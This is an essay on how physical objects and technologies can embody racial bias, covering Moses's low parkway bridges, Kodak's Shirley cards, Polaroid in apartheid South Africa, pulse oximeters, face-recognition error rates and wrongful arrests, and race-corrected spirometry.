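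Winner's main example of a chosen design concerned Robert Moses, who controlled much of New York's road and park building for decades. Many overpasses on his Long Island parkways were too low for a twelve-foot bus, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner, relying on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, *The Power Broker* (1974), wrote that Moses intended this. Car owners, who were mostly White and better off, could drive to Jones Beach, the large public park Moses had built on the coast. Poor and Black New Yorkers, who depended on buses, could not get there by parkway.

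The sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed this story in "Do Politics Have Artefacts?" (1999). He pointed out that the law already barred buses and commercial traffic from the parkways, and that low bridges were common on such roads elsewhere in the country. Higher bridges would have cost more, and no vehicle allowed on the road needed them. People could also reach the beaches by other routes. In a reply in the same journal, Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper compared the story to an urban legend. They noted that buses did run to Jones Beach, and that scholars kept repeating the story because it illustrated its point so neatly. They also doubted that an object has any fixed political meaning apart from what people say about it.

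Caro's evidence for the motive was one man's memory, decades later. Sidney Shapiro, a longtime aide to Moses, recalled that Moses expected politicians to lift the ban on buses one day and wanted bridges that would outlast the law. If Shapiro was right, the ban doesn't count against the story, because the bridges were meant to keep buses out even after its repeal.

In 2017 the historian Thomas Campanella found that bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway had an average clearance of about nine feet, against a little over ten on two similar parkways north of the city. This fits Shapiro's account, since the Long Island bridges were unusually low even for a parkway, but a twelve-foot bus wouldn't have fitted under a ten-foot bridge either.

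Benjamin retells the story more cautiously than most writers, calling it "iconic (yet still disputed)". She then says that whatever Moses intended, how people build the physical world reflects and reinforces social hierarchies. That may be true, but the bridges are evidence for it only if they kept away people who would otherwise have come, and Joerges denies that they did.

Benjamin also describes a crash in April 2018, when a charter bus taking high school students home from the airport after a trip to Europe hit one of the low bridges. The driver's navigation system had given no warning about them. The crash seriously injured six people and hurt dozens more. Hundreds of similar accidents had already happened, despite warning signs and sensors. Benjamin argues that a barrier built against one group can also injure the people it was meant to favour. The crash also shows that the bridges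 still stop buses, long after Moses's death and without anyone wanting them to.

Winner thought an object could be political without anyone plotting to make it so. Another of his examples was a tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. It was so expensive that only large farms could use it, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Thousands of farm workers lost their jobs. Winner attributed this to a research programme that kept favouring people who were already powerful.

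### When a biased object becomes an oppressive one

Winner left open how to tell an oppressive object from one that merely inconveniences some people. In *Oppressive Things* (2021), the philosophers Liao and Huebner address this question through a series of cases.

A coin that lands on heads too often is biased only in a statistical sense. A slot machine that favours the casino costs people money, but it treats all players alike. Right-handed scissors and chainsaws put left-handed people at a disadvantage, and a chainsaw can seriously injure them. But left-handed people in the United States today don't also face worse treatment from employers, landlords and courts, so Liao and Huebner don't call the chainsaw oppressive, though it might be in a society that persecuted left-handed people.

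They take their understanding of oppression from the political theorist Iris Marion Young. Oppressed people, on her account, live under unjust power relations that restrict their ability to develop and use their capacities and to express what they need and think. An object is oppressive, according to Liao and Huebner, if it meets three conditions:

1. Its bias runs in the same direction as the rest of the oppression.
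2. It is causally connected to that oppression, for example because earlier prejudice or neglect influenced its design.
3. The influence also runs the other way, so that the object affects what people go on to think and do.

The third condition separates racist things from mere symbols of racism. A mammy jar, a kitchen jar in the form of a caricatured Black servant, met all three conditions in a Jim Crow kitchen. If someone hides the same jar in an attic and forgets about it, it still expresses the stereotype but no longer influences anybody, so Liao and Huebner would not count it as a racist thing. An object with no racial imagery can also qualify. They consider how racist a thing is to be a matter of degree, depending on how closely it is tied to the wider system.

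None of the conditions mentions what the designer wanted. Liao and Carbonell take the same approach in *Materialized Oppression in Medical Tools and Technologies*, where they describe "oppression without oppressors", in which neither the maker nor the user of a device needs to hold discriminatory attitudes. The second condition does, however, require a link to earlier attitudes or practices. One example is the pulse oximeter, a fingertip sensor that tends to overestimate oxygen levels in people with darker skin. Liao and Carbonell accept that the direction of the error is an accident of physics, but they don't think it was an accident that manufacturers tested the devices mainly on light-skinned people, or that studies reporting the problem had so little effect.

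Under these conditions, Moses's state of mind no longer decides the argument over his bridges. The bridges meet the first condition if Black New Yorkers depended on buses more than White New Yorkers did. They meet the second if planners gave little weight to people without cars, even if no one plotted to exclude anyone. The third condition is the difficult one, and Joerges's evidence matters most there. As long as the law kept buses off the parkways, higher bridges would have made little difference to who reached the beach. They would have mattered only if the state had lifted the ban, or if the low bridges were a reason for keeping it.

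The first condition is less strict than it seems. Liao and Carbonell say that a device can be oppressive by making doctors overlook illness in a group or by making them overdiagnose and overtreat it. Both errors can do harm, but if either can count as running the same way as the oppression, an investigator could call almost any gap between groups oppressive. To avoid this, the investigator has to work out how each kind of error harms patients before looking at which one the device makes.

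### From objects to habits and beliefs

It is easier to see how prejudice could affect an object's design than how an object could affect prejudice. To explain the second influence, Liao and Huebner borrow the concept of material anchors from the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins. These are features of the physical world that hold a pattern of thought or behaviour steady.

Their everyday example is a traveller who opens a rented apartment with a key card and finds that the light switch does nothing. The traveller sees a slot on the wall and puts the card in it, and the lights come on. The traveller might have suspected a blown bulb, but had learned from frequent hotel stays to try the card first. Most people with the same experience would do the same, so the card and the slot help each person keep the habit and make it common to many people.

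Liao and Huebner think objects can teach racial habits in a similar way. The writer Syreeta McFadden, for instance, found that colour film recorded brown skin so badly that she hated photographing it and began to avoid group pictures. Liao and Huebner also describe a longer loop in which film equipment influences who looks good on screen, which influences whom directors cast, and manufacturers eventually design new equipment around the same faces. They present the later steps as easy to imagine, not as a finding.

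Liao and Carbonell describe a better-documented loop with the spirometer, which measures lung capacity. Racial beliefs influenced how doctors read the results, and the results then seemed to confirm those beliefs. Doctors and officials act on the numbers, which look more objective than a colleague's opinion because they come from a machine, so the spirometer affects behaviour fairly directly. It is much less clear how a soap dispenser would do so. *Materialized Microaggression*, a conference abstract, treats dispensers that work less well for darker-skinned people as both results of injustice and causes of further injustice. To cause further injustice, the failures would have to change what somebody thinks or does afterwards, beyond the annoyance at the sink.

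Some indirect evidence supports the general idea. Psychologists have tried many ways of reducing implicit bias, meaning automatic associations that people may not consciously endorse. According to Liao and Huebner, only a few had any practical effect, and no effect lasted longer than a day. They attribute this to participants returning to the same surroundings, which pulled them towards their old associations.

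This is plausible, but the effects of brief exercises might fade quickly for many other reasons. Surroundings also include friends, news reports and segregated neighbourhoods, and the experiments can't separate their effects from those of objects. Liao and Huebner acknowledge that racist things are only one influence among many. They also imagine new humans, free of present-day racial biases, who inherit all our cameras, films and apps, and predict that these people would come to see lighter skin as more beautiful. A real test would have to change the objects and keep everything else the same.

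### The neutral-tool objection

The obvious objection is that "people have politics, not things", as Winner put the view he was arguing against. The philosopher J. L. A. Garcia gives it a firmer basis. He holds that racism lies fundamentally in a person's will, in what someone wants or intends for other people. A bridge has no will, so on this view a tool is neutral, and the wrong lies with whoever designed it badly, used it to harm people or didn't care enough to replace it.

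A related objection is that calling a sensor "biased" might make a technical tendency sound like prejudice. A coin and a bigot may both be biased, but only the bigot has done anything wrong. Liao and Huebner reply that anything that reliably produces a certain outcome is biased in a minimal sense, and that its place in a wider system determines whether the bias matters morally. This clarifies how they use the word but does not refute Garcia, and they say his kind of account may still be useful in other contexts.

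They also concede that no object is racist in itself, and that the mammy jar changes status when someone moves it to the attic, although the jar stays the same. But many ordinary properties depend on surroundings. A coin is money only because people accept it, and it is still money. So the jar's change in status doesn't show that the racism comes entirely from people, as a defender of neutral tools could argue.

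Their best reply is that objects can outlast the attitudes and institutions that produced them. A new parks commissioner with no prejudice would inherit the same low bridges. It also isn't enough to blame how people use an object, since the bus driver in 2018 wasn't using the bridge to exclude anyone. *How Materialized Oppression Contributes to Bioethics*, a Bioethics Today editorial on Liao and Carbonell's work, criticises the view that only social forces matter, because that view largely overlooks how a device's features affect the way people use it.

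Garcia could accept all of this. He could say that a river can also separate two neighbourhoods, yet nobody calls it racist, and that the wrong is the decision to leave the bridge as it is. The two sides may then agree about every fact and disagree only over the word "racist", the same dispute that divided Benjamin and McWhorter.

Benjamin rejects the idea that technology is a neutral tool, but she sometimes reasons as if it were one. Luchs points out that when Benjamin praises Appolition, the bail-fund app, she judges it by the purpose it serves, as someone who believed tools were neutral would. Luchs would rather examine how the software classifies people, since two programs with equally good aims can work quite differently.

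### Blame and repair

The disagreement matters in practice when nobody meant any harm, because an investigator who looks only for bad intent may stop too soon. Liao and Carbonell describe a hip implant that harmed women more often than men. The philosopher Katrina Hutchison traced the harm to many separate decisions in design, testing, approval and use, all of which took men's bodies as the norm. Most of these decisions would have done little damage on their own. Hutchison calls this a moral aggregation problem, and Liao and Carbonell think racial bias in medical devices often arises in the same way. They want regulators, manufacturers and clinicians to take responsibility for this bias as part of their jobs, whether or not they caused it.

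When responsibility is spread this widely, everyone can wait for someone else to act. Liao and Carbonell themselves warn that an apparently objective number can free people from accountability for a decision. Defenders of the neutral-tool view are right to keep asking which people are responsible, including who has the power to change the device now.

Repairing an object that excludes people requires attention to its physical design. In 1990 disabled protesters left their wheelchairs and crutches at the foot of the US Capitol and crawled up the steps, which helped to win passage of the Americans with Disabilities Act. Liao and Huebner use the steps as an example of an object that excludes people without anyone's ill will, because a wheelchair can't go up them however members of Congress feel about its user. They recommend extending universal design, which means planning for many kinds of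 bodies from the start, to objects that disadvantage racial groups.

Changing the object isn't always enough, or even safe. Liao and Carbonell argue that once people have built their routines around a device, correcting it can cause new harm. They propose several overlapping measures because they assume each will miss something. For medical devices, these include warning labels, stricter evidence before approval, and paying doctors for the time it takes to interpret a result properly. Long Island's signs and sensors, which failed to prevent the 2018 crash, show why a warning may not be enough. No single authority controls all these measures. Liao and Carbonell hope that independent institutes and advocacy groups will coordinate some of the work, but they admit that there is no easy answer.

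They also say that biased devices are not necessarily a main cause of unequal health, or the first thing to fix. The same caution applies to the bridges. A county that wanted more people without cars to reach the beach might do better to run extra buses on the other roads than to rebuild Moses's low overpasses.

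## Cameras, sensors and face recognition

Colour film is one of the clearest cases of an assumption about customers becoming a physical property of a product. The emulsion, the film's light-sensitive coating, records detail only within a limited range of brightness, called the dynamic range. Chemists decide how wide to make this range and which tones to favour. If they test the film mostly on pictures of White people, it will record pale skin well and lose detail in dark skin, whatever the photographer thinks about race.

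### Colour film and the Shirley cards

The main evidence comes from the communication scholar Lorna Roth, who interviewed staff at Kodak and at television networks in six countries. In *Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm* (2009), she described a "light-skin bias" in colour film and digital cameras that photographers had to work around.

The bias was also present in photo laboratories. Kodak supplied many of them with printers, which had to be calibrated. According to 99% Invisible's *Shirley Cards*, Kodak sent out a finished print of a White employee, Shirley Page, next to some colour swatches, along with a negative of the same picture. Technicians printed the negative, compared their test prints with Kodak's, and used the settings that made Shirley look right for everybody else's photos. Later cards showed other light-skinned women, but technicians still called them all Shirley, and many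 of the cards carried the word "normal".

Benjamin (2019), in *Coded Exposure*, the third chapter of her book, traces the underexposure of dark skin to these cards, which are only part of the explanation. A better card could have helped a technician print a negative well, but it could not have restored detail that the emulsion had failed to record.

The problem became obvious when children of different colours sat for the same school photograph. A photographer could add light for one dark-skinned child, but in a group the extra light washed out the pale faces. Roth's later essay *A Matter of Skin* (Revista ZUM, 2016) recounts that parents complained about such pictures in Rochester, New York, Kodak's home town, in the 1950s. Kodak's staff discussed the complaints, but executives told Roth that the company widened its range of browns in the 1960s and 1970s because of pressure from a chocolate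 maker and some furniture makers. Their advertisements couldn't show the difference between milk and dark chocolate, or one wood and another. Kodak also wanted to compete with Fuji in Japan. By the 1990s it was selling a consumer film that a research manager praised for capturing "the details of a dark horse in low light", which Roth suspects was a discreet way of mentioning dark skin.

Dark skin reflects less light, but Kodak's later films still recorded browns better, so the earlier limit was at least partly a matter of priorities. Benjamin quotes a photographer who calls the failure a choice, not a technical issue. It was both, since the improvement took new chemistry and Kodak chose when to pay for it. The evidence about Kodak's motives is weaker than the evidence about the film, because it depends on what employees remembered years later. Many of them first told Roth that only science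 had guided the design.

Roth thinks the designers had little awareness of how their work represented race. She doesn't accuse them of racism, and she writes that technologies can't be racist in themselves. Roth is one of Benjamin's main sources for this example and agrees with her about the effect, but she sides with McWhorter on the use of the word "racist".

Digital cameras had similar failures. In 2009 customers found that a Hewlett-Packard webcam turned to follow a White face but stopped when a dark-skinned person entered the frame. The company blamed low light. A Nikon camera kept displaying a warning to Asian users that someone might have blinked. Benjamin contrasts these products with a phone that the Chinese company Tecno Mobile designed for sub-Saharan Africa and advertised for its pictures of dark-skinned people. Tecno's customers were mostly Black, so it had a commercial reason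 to solve the problem that Kodak had put off.

### Polaroid in South Africa

A good photograph of a dark-skinned person can do more harm than a bad one when it is used to control where that person goes. Under apartheid, Black South Africans had to carry passbooks that controlled their movement into cities, and officials could jail, fine or deport anyone caught without one. The government took many of the passbook photographs with Polaroid equipment.

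Polaroidland's *Polaroid and Apartheid* recounts how Caroline Hunter, a young Polaroid chemist, found a mock-up of a passbook in a company lab in 1970. She and a colleague, Ken Williams, founded the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement. One of its flyers read "Polaroid Imprisons Black People in 60 Seconds", a reference to the time a picture took to develop. Polaroid first denied doing business in South Africa, but an independent distributor was selling its products there. The company sent a delegation, which recommended staying and pressing local affiliates to hire and pay Black workers better. Polaroid eventually fired Hunter and Williams, and it left South Africa in 1977.

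Sources disagree about why Polaroid's ID-2 identity camera had a button that made the flash brighter. The artists Adam Broomberg and Oliver Chanarin, who took the camera to South Africa for an exhibition, believed that Polaroid had added the button for the passbooks. Cho likewise writes in *Darkroom Material*, citing two other scholars, that the company deliberately modified the camera to illuminate Black people's features. According to Polaroidland, however, engineers set the camera up for White skin because most American customers were White, and added the button for anyone with darker skin, wherever they lived.

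Broomberg argued that black skin absorbs 42 percent more light and that the button raised the flash by exactly 42 percent. The match proves very little, because skin comes in many shades and no single figure describes them all. And if one face reflects 42 percent less light than another, the flash has to be about 72 percent brighter to compensate (1 / 0.58 = 1.72). An order from Pretoria or an engineer's memo about the button would be much better evidence.

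Benjamin says only that the button helped officials photograph Black citizens for the passbooks, which could be true whoever it was meant for. Even Polaroidland says Polaroid's executives probably treated white skin as the norm and dark skin as a variation. If so, the button corrected a biased default, and the apartheid government used that correction to police the people whom the default had underexposed.

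### How a soap dispenser misses a hand

An automatic soap dispenser detects hands without taking a picture. A small lamp emits infrared light, which people can't see, and a hand under the nozzle reflects some of it back to a sensor next to the lamp. The sensor turns this light into an electrical signal, and the pump runs if the signal is stronger than a cutoff.

Suppose an empty basin returns a signal of 20, a dark hand 45 and a pale hand 60. The dispenser works for both hands if the cutoff is 40, but only for the pale one if it is 50. An engineer might prefer 50 because a higher cutoff stops a shiny basin or a passing sleeve from setting off the pump. If everyone who tested the prototype had pale hands, nobody would notice that it didn't work for dark ones.

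In 2017 Chukwuemeka Afigbo, who worked for Facebook, posted a video that made the problem famous. A dispenser gave soap to a White man's hand and none to a Black man's, until the Black man held a white paper towel under it. This suggested that the sensor was responding to how much light came back, not to warmth or to the way the hand moved. The video shows only one dispenser, and other models may never have had the fault, because it is easy to avoid. Melanin, the main pigment in skin, absorbs much less infrared than visible light, so a dispenser with a brighter lamp or a lower cutoff should work for almost everyone.

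### Pulse oximeters

The pulse oximeter, the fingertip sensor that Liao and Carbonell use as an example of materialised oppression, also shines light at skin, but a mistake can cost a patient much more than a squirt of soap. It estimates the share of haemoglobin in the arteries that is carrying oxygen. Haemoglobin is the protein that makes blood red, and it absorbs different colours depending on whether it carries oxygen. The device works like this:

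1. Two small lamps shine through the finger, one red and one infrared. Haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared than haemoglobin without it.
2. A detector on the other side measures how much of each gets through. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the finger, so a small part of the signal pulses, while skin, bone and the rest of the blood block a steady amount.
3. For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part by the steady part. It then divides the result for red by the result for infrared, which gives a ratio, R.
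4. It converts R into a percentage with a table. Manufacturers build the table by having volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while a laboratory measures the oxygen in their blood.

A common textbook approximation of the table is that saturation equals 110 minus 25 times R. An R of 0.8 gives 90 percent.

Melanin doesn't pulse, so the division in the third step would cancel it out if each lamp gave off exactly one wavelength. But a real red lamp gives off a narrow band, and melanin absorbs more of the shorter wavelengths in it. The light that reaches a dark-skinned patient's blood is therefore slightly different from the light the table is based on. Less light also gets through, which makes the pulse harder to separate from noise. If R comes out at 0.7 instead of 0.8, the screen shows 92.5 percent for a patient whose real figure is 90.

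Doctors reported pulse oximeter errors in patients with darker skin decades before the pandemic, but the subject got little attention until a short letter appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine. In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes. One group of patients had received extra oxygen at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2020, and the other had been in intensive care at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The researchers took oximeter readings between 92 and 96 percent, which most doctors would find reassuring, and counted how often the blood test showed less than 88 percent.

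| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 88 of 749 measurements (11.7 percent) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6 percent) |
| 178 hospitals | 160 of 939 (17.0 percent) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2 percent) |

Oximeters missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. The result is convincing partly because it appeared in two separate sets of patients. However, the researchers had only the race listed in medical records, which is a crude guide to skin colour. The study also relied on arterial blood tests, which doctors order mainly for very sick patients, so these rates don't apply to a healthy person using an oximeter at home.

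Later research looked at how the errors affected patients' care. Fawzy and colleagues (2022) studied people in hospital with Covid-19, when guidelines tied some treatments to an oxygen level of 94 percent or below. They estimated that oximeters overstated oxygen in Asian, Black and Hispanic patients relative to White patients. When doctors did eventually recognise that patients were eligible for treatment, they did so about an hour later for Black patients than for White patients. More than half of the patients whose eligibility doctors never recognised were Black.

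In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommended that manufacturers include some dark-skinned volunteers in their studies, with at least two in a small study. Researchers at Johns Hopkins later searched the FDA's public clearance summaries for 17 terms about race, ethnicity or skin colour. Sleep Review reported that only 25 percent of the summaries since 2016 contained any of these terms, up from 4.1 percent before the recommendation. The search probably understates how many manufacturers tested a diverse group, since they could have done so without mentioning it in the summary, but a doctor choosing a device couldn't have learned about those tests from the summary.

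In January 2025 the FDA proposed stricter recommendations in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). The agency acknowledged in its press release that the devices' accuracy differs somewhat between people with lighter and darker skin. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the draft recommends including more participants and assessing their skin colour with both a ten-shade chart, the Monk Skin Tone scale, and an objective measurement. This would be a clear improvement on using race, because the device's light is affected by skin pigment, not race. However, the recommendations aren't binding, and in April 2026 the FDA's page still described them as a draft and "Not for implementation".

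A commentary summarised in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* called the draft a great step forward but warned that it could have harmful side effects without refinement. Medtronic, a large manufacturer, has announced FDA clearance for a processor designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones. A comparison like the one Sjoding and colleagues made could test whether it does so in hospitals.

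### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini was a researcher at the MIT Media Lab when she found that face software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. With Timnit Gebru, she then tested commercial products systematically in *Gender Shades* (2018). They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and sorted the faces by skin type on a scale that dermatologists use. They ran the pictures through programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed whether each person was a man or a woman. The programs' error rates, in percent, were:

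| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Looking at skin colour or sex alone would have hidden the worst results. Face++ did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men, but it misclassified a third of the darker women.

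The companies responded quickly. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a paper published in 2019, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5 percent for Microsoft, 4 percent for Face++ and 17 percent for IBM. Amazon's product, which the first study hadn't included, got 31 percent wrong. The original figures are now out of date, and many people misunderstand what they measured. They show how often the software wrongly guessed a stranger's sex, which is a different task from recognising a particular person, and only mistakes in recognition can give police the wrong name.

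### How a threshold produces false matches

A face recognition program turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called a template. It calculates a similarity score for two templates and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. In one-to-one verification, such as unlocking a phone, it makes a single comparison. In a one-to-many search, it compares one photograph with a collection, called a gallery.

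The program can miss a match between two pictures of the same person, or it can falsely match two different people. Raising the threshold for a match reduces false matches but causes more misses. The engineer faced the same choice with the soap dispenser.

A small difference in scores between groups can produce a large difference in false matches. Suppose that in one group, the scores for pairs of strangers follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1, and that the threshold for a match is 4. About one pair in 32,000 will score above it. In a second group, the program scores strangers as slightly more alike, so the whole curve sits one unit higher. The threshold is then three units above the average, and about one pair in 740 exceeds it. The one-unit shift multiplies the rate of false matches by more than 40, even though the program applies the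 same threshold to both groups.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page from the US standards institute that tests these programs, says such a shift can arise when the training data contain too few faces from a group. Misses have different causes and depend heavily on picture quality. Underexposed dark skin is one of NIST's examples. Kodak's old problem therefore mainly causes misses, while false match rates differ between groups even in excellent photographs.

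Searching a gallery magnifies the difference, because every photograph in it is another chance of a false match. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives a hypothetical example with a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. Searching for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who aren't in the gallery would produce about 200 false matches for the women and 8 for the men, even though the gallery contains four times as many men.

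A separate threshold for each group would be a simple remedy, but NIST points out that a system usually can't adjust itself to whoever is in the photograph. It recommends setting the threshold for the group with the most false matches, which protects that group but causes more missed matches for everyone.

### What NIST has measured

NIST published its first large study of demographic differences in face recognition in 2019, using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Many programs had false match rates ten to a hundred times higher for some groups than for others. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* replied that even the higher rates were low in absolute terms. In one of its examples, the rate for Black women was ten times the rate for White men, but still 0.1 percent.

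That is a fair answer for unlocking a phone but a poor one for a search. At a false match rate of 0.1 percent, comparing a Black woman's photograph with those of 1,000 other Black women would produce at least one false match about 63 percent of the time, if the comparisons are independent. Operators who search large galleries therefore use stricter thresholds, and some programs don't treat a search as a series of separate comparisons. But a tenfold gap between groups can persist at the stricter setting.

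Programs have improved a great deal since then. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), who runs NIST's tests, described adding a 2004 portrait of himself to photos of 12 million other people. Ten current programs found it when he searched with much later pictures, including one in full profile. Programs still miss matches because of poor images, long gaps in time, injuries and children's faces.

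False matches are still more common for some groups than for others. In NIST figures updated in December 2025, one program falsely matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons. The rate was about one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. Each comparison paired people of the same sex, age group and country, which is harder than comparing random strangers, but NIST used good portraits for all of them.

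NIST also tests searches of a gallery of about 350,000 people from four parts of the world. It sets each program's match threshold so that two in every 1,000 searches for Eastern European women who aren't in the gallery produce a false match. In its examples of uneven results, the rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women, or about 40 percent of searches, and about 19 times as high for West African women. In another example, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

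These gaps come partly from the makeup of the gallery, which held more than three times as many East Asian as Eastern European women. NIST suggests dividing each group's rate by its numbers in the gallery to estimate how often the program confuses two people in that group. This reduces the factor of 200 to about 60. The gallery held relatively few West African women, so the correction raises their factor from 19 to about 50. This method is approximate, but it shows how a gallery with few Black faces could make a program look fairer than it is.

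The large differences between programs matter for Benjamin's argument because they suggest, together with NIST's results, that uneven errors come largely from choices in development. A police force that buys a bad program could therefore have bought a better one. Benjamin reports that programs from China, Japan and South Korea recognised East Asian faces better than White faces, while the reverse was true of programs from France, Germany and the United States.

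### Wrongful arrests

A detective with a picture from a security camera usually wants a list of leads. Grother explains that police have therefore often searched with no similarity threshold, so the program returns a fixed number of faces, perhaps eight, however poor the resemblance. If the culprit isn't in the database, all eight people are innocent, and the false alarm rate is 100 percent for every group. This means the unequal rates in NIST's tables don't translate directly into unequal arrests. Whose photographs the police hold matters more. Benjamin cites a Georgetown study which found that Black people were overrepresented in American police departments' databases.

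The identification then depends on the person who looks through the list. People are bad at matching unfamiliar faces, and worse when they are tired, untrained or looking at faces from a group they seldom see. Grother cites research by White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in which people searching such lists for an adult made mistakes more than half the time. Passport officers did no better than students, though specialist face examiners did.

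The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States as of March 2026. Most of those arrested were Black. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault. Police had arrested him without corroborating evidence after a search with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when officers held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant. The report also describes a White grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and lost her home.

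The nine known cases are a minimum, because a defendant may never learn that a face search started the case. They are also few compared with the 2,878 arrests that New York's police made with the technology in its first five years. Neither figure gives an error rate. The cases also can't show why most of the victims were Black. The programs may have confused Black faces more often, or police may have run more searches for Black suspects, using galleries with more Black people in them. Officers may also have been more willing to believe a bad match when the suspect was Black. These explanations could all be true at once.

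In these cases, the program's mistake caused harm only because somebody also ignored a pregnancy or failed to check an alibi. The federation's report makes the same point about Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used face recognition to look for shoplifters from 2012 to 2020. Staff confronted customers over false matches, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. The company used poor photographs, trained its employees badly and put the system mainly in non-White neighbourhoods, where even a program equally accurate for all races would have produced most of its false alarms.

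### Tests of British police systems

British police use face recognition to search old images and to scan crowds, and government scientists have tested the two uses separately. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory reported on the live-scanning software used by London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups at the setting the forces normally used, but Black people were falsely matched more often at lower settings.

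The laboratory's results for the Police National Database, which the Home Office published in December 2025, were much worse. At one setting, searches for people who weren't in the database produced a false match 0.04 percent of the time for White people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people (9.9 percent for Black women). The Home Office said it had bought a new program that showed no significant bias in testing.

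According to The Guardian, police leaders raised the old program's threshold for a match after learning of its bias, then reversed the decision when forces complained about losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 percent. The bias was not only a technical problem, since the police had a partial remedy and gave it up because it made the tool less useful to them.

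Results from street use are harder to interpret. The Metropolitan Police counted ten false alerts among more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025, and eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to show whether this imbalance came from a fault in the program or from the make-up of the crowds and the watchlist (the people police were looking for).

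### Better recognition and more surveillance

Benjamin writes that Black people are "seen too much" through surveillance and "not enough" by the software. If a company corrects its program by adding more dark faces to the training data, it may also give the police a better tool for watching the people they already watch most. The writer Zoé Samudzi took this argument to its logical conclusion in a 2019 Daily Beast article headlined "Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep It That Way."

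The natural reply to Samudzi is that accuracy prevents false arrests, and NIST's measurements make that reply stronger than it was in 2019. Samudzi's argument would hold if inaccurate programs overlooked Black people, but NIST finds that groups differ much more in false matches than in misses. A program that is bad at telling Black women apart therefore gives the police more wrong suspects rather than hiding Black women from them. Keeping it inaccurate would occasionally protect the person the police were looking for, but hardly anyone else.

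Better accuracy still can't guarantee fewer false matches. In NIST's arithmetic, their number depends on how many people the police search for, how often the program confuses them, and how many photographs it compares them with. Engineers can improve only the error rate. If they cut it to a tenth and the police scan ten times as many faces in response, just as many innocent people will have to explain themselves. Greater accuracy also makes wider use easier to justify.

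Accurate face recognition can also do harm. Police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children, but an accurate search can also find a peaceful protester. The passbook photographs did their harm by identifying people correctly, and sharper pictures would have made that system more effective. Whether a Black Londoner benefits from an accurate camera on the high street depends on who is on the watchlist and what officers do after an alert, which is why some campaigners want to ban such uses instead of improving them.

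The dilemma doesn't apply to every device that fails on dark skin. Giving a Black patient an accurate oximeter reading harms nobody, because the patient wants the measurement and the doctor uses it to help. Benjamin's category of coded exposure covers both oximeters and police cameras. Both need better engineering, but police cameras also require a decision about whether to use them on people at all.

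## Medicine: formulas that use race and algorithms that do not

Pulse oximeters give inaccurate readings for some Black patients because manufacturers paid too little attention to skin colour. Other errors arose from using race deliberately. For decades laboratories adjusted lung and kidney results according to the race on a patient's record, which doctors call race correction. American hospitals have also used software that underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though it had no information about race. Leaving race out of a calculation therefore solves only some of these problems.

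### From the plantation to the software

A spirometer measures how much air a person can breathe out. John Hutchinson invented it in London in the mid-nineteenth century and used it to show how lung capacity varies with height. American slaveholders already had a theory that Black people's lungs were different. *Promoting Anti-Racism in Clinical Practice* recounts that Thomas Jefferson's *Notes on the State of Virginia*, written around 1780, mentions a supposed "difference of structure in the pulmonary apparatus".

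Samuel Cartwright, a plantation doctor, used the new instrument to compare enslaved Black people with free White people. He found that lung function was about 20 percent lower in the enslaved group and concluded that Black people were biologically suited to slavery. Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) point out in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* that later researchers found similar gaps and also attributed them to biology, without seriously considering hunger, bad housing or lack of medical care. The Black mathematician Kelly Miller attacked this reasoning at the time, but few doctors took notice. Braun (2014) describes in *Breathing Race into the Machine* a large study from the end of the Civil War that appeared to confirm the difference. People then cited it as evidence that former slaves were unfit for freedom.

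The modern correction owes a lot to a 1974 comparison of Black and White asbestos workers, which found a 13 percent difference in lung function but did not account for the workers' social and environmental circumstances. Manufacturers built versions of that figure into spirometers around the world. By 2018, American machines typically applied a correction of 10 to 15 percent for patients labelled "Black" and 4 to 6 percent for those labelled "Asian", according to *Science reflects history as society influences science* (2018). Operators had to enter the patient's race before the test but didn't necessarily know how the machine used it.

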